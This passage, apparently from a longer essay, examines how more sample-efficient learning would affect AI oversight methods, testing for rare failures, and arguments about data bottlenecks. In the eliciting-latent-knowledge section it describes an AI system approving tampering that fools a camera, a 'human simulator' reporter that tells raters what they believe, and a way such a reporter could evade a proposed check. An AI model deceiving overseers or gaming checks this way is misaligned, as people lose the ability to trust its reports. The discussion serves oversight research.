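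Delay matters even more if people have to approve an AI system's actions before it takes them, because the system sits idle during each review. Learning from fewer examples would not reduce the number of actions to approve, but it could reduce the human feedback needed to train a model to review the routine ones.

### The effect on each method

A reward model that learns from fewer labels also needs fewer to pick up the raters' shared mistakes. If people prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, about 70 comparisons are usually enough to reveal the tendency. A model that already represents length could learn this preference quickly and apply it to every later answer. The developer still needs new labels as the policy changes, though each round can be smaller.

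Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed in inverse reinforcement learning. For a task with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound was about 19,200 demonstrations. It would fall to about 2,900 if the learner already knew that only three of those features mattered.

Faster learning doesn't help when several rewards explain the behaviour equally well. The student who studies on 73% of evenings may enjoy studying, or she may dislike it but care about her exam. A language model trained on a lot of text about students might give the second explanation nine times the probability of the first. That ratio will be the same after a thousand evenings, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The model will usually be right, but watching the students who do enjoy studying will never correct its mistake about them.

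Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their errors. Prior knowledge could also help with this problem. People often write about what others wanted and where they went wrong, so a model can learn the usual assumptions from text. Someone then has to decide whether those assumptions are good.

With iterated amplification, the developer could collect fewer but more careful decompositions. The earlier budget of 2,000 hours covered 24,000 steps of five minutes each. If the model that imitates the person's part needed only 2,400 steps, the person could spend 50 minutes on each. If the extra time reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the trained models made no additional mistakes, the share of 364-question trees without an error would rise from 2.6% to 69%. Voting could reduce independent mistakes even further, but spending longer on each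 step may also correct mistakes that voters would share.

In debate, models could learn to predict human judgements from fewer examples. That would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because learning faster from labels would not enable a debater to factor a large number that it couldn't factor before.

### Learning what people would say

A learner that quickly works out what is true may also quickly work out what its raters believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the danger with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the outcome looks good, so they might approve a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image.

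To predict the fake image correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers could therefore add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on scenes that people understand well enough to label confidently, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes that people don't understand.

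At least two kinds of reporter would fit the labels. A direct translator converts the system's own picture of events into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. On the labelled scenes, people are right, so the two reporters agree. On a scene with tampering that a viewer can't detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

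A label on which the reporters agree gives no information about which one training has produced, and this is true whether the learner needs a million labels or ten. Which reporter the developer gets depends on which is easier for training to find, and nobody knows that in advance.

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it predicts them. Suppose the simulator gives a person's mistaken label a probability of 99%, while the translator, allowing for occasional random errors, gives it 1%. One such mistake shifts the odds towards the simulator by a factor of 99, and two shift them by about 9,800. An efficient learner could therefore become a human simulator after very few mistakes. This is another reason to buy fewer, more careful labels. If 1% of 10,000 quick labels were wrong in a way the simulator predicts, the learner would see 100 such mistakes, while 1,000 careful labels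 with an error rate of 0.1% would contain one.

Careful investigation also lets people label harder scenes, including some where the reporters disagree. The developers could install more cameras and pay experts to spend days looking for signs of tampering. But a more capable system may find plans that fool these experts too.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state or are hard to predict. This might help, because a translator's answers would have these properties. However, a human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person who saw the video might believe in. Its answers would then vary without becoming more honest.

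An experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that a model can do better than imitate its raters. The task was to work out which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time on the test examples, while the model trained on its own consistent labels reached 80%, the same as with correct labels. When the researchers gave the model people's labels as examples instead, it did much worse. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the answers because they knew who had written each post. In the vault, a human simulator's answers might also be consistent with each other, so searching for consistent labels would not necessarily rule out the simulator.

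### Rare failures

A small set of labels is less likely to include rare cases. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance. A developer who switches from many cheap labels to a few expensive ones therefore has to search for dangerous cases deliberately or create them, and she may not think of the ones that matter.

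She also needs evidence that the training worked, which can take far more judgements than the training itself. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 actions, she needs to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find no failures. That number is the same whether the system learned from 100 labels or 100 million. At $100 per careful check, the test would cost $3 million, compared with $100,000 for the 1,000 training labels in the toy model.

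Testers can reduce their work by concentrating on situations where failures seem likely, or by having another model search for them. Both approaches help only if the search covers the situations where failures occur. A human simulator would also pass ordinary tests, because the people who check its answers share the beliefs of the people it simulates.

### Would better learners end the shortage?

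Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that more efficient learning would remove most shortages of training data. Today's algorithms might need millions of recorded examples to learn each job in the economy, which could take decades to collect. According to the essay, AI systems that took over AI research and improved their own software faster and faster would develop algorithms that learn from about as many examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in a profession recorded their work for four months, the recordings would cover about 300 years of experience.

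Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed inside a data centre could still work on messy real tasks. Methods of learning usually transfer well, it says, even though trained networks often fail outside their subject. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, learned both games. The Transformer, which underlies current language models, began as a design for text but also works for images and sound. Human learning also transferred, from hunting on the savannah to physics.

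The essay suggests four ways to reach human efficiency: better training algorithms, better use of examples in a model's prompt, training data that AI systems produce themselves, and entirely new approaches. It acknowledges that current systems need more data than people to learn a new skill, and that nobody is sure how much large language models have improved on this. A lack of data may also delay the automation of AI research. For example, there is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few recordings of good research judgement.

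Forethought also describes a limit on data quality. Developers now improve their data partly by paying skilled people for better demonstrations, but this stops working once a system is better than those people. The system then has to produce better examples itself, for instance by thinking for longer, as in iterated amplification. Forethought expects this limit to slow progress but not stop it, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

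The argument is strongest for tasks with a clear test of success, such as writing a program that runs, and weaker for learning what people want. Three hundred years of recordings would show what accountants do but, like any demonstrations, would not settle why they do it. A researcher can measure whether a new algorithm learns Go faster, but to measure whether it learns honesty faster, she needs labels that distinguish honest answers from merely convincing ones.

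The undated online post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that all the human labour available would not be enough to make AI systems robustly safe, even for fairly simple behaviour that people can judge unaided. It challenges the view that a few thousand examples or a written constitution are nearly enough, and that developers could, if necessary, pay everyone in the world to provide feedback. It concludes that more efficient learning will probably be necessary, perhaps along with different kinds of system.

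The post gives no calculation, and whether the claim is true depends on what "robustly" means. Testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks, which a large company could afford. Testing for a rate of one in a trillion takes about 3 trillion checks. If each check took two minutes, the work would occupy 50 million people for a year. If each took an hour, it would occupy 1.5 billion. A service that handles 3 billion requests a day reaches a trillion in less than a year, so such a strict standard is not absurd if a single failure could be catastrophic.

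Forethought and the post both say that learning from fewer examples would help. They differ partly because Forethought's question is how many examples a system needs to become good at a job, while the post's is what would make the system reliable. Even a perfect learner would not reduce the number of random checks needed to detect a rare failure. A commenter on the post adds that research into efficient learning also makes AI systems more capable, so it could bring forward the situations where reliability matters most.

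AI assistants could do most of the checking, but according to the post, this would make the argument for safety circular, because a system would count as safe only if the assistant that checked it was safe. People would have to test at least the first assistant without AI help. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous actions, they would have to find or create about 3,000 examples known to be dangerous themselves.
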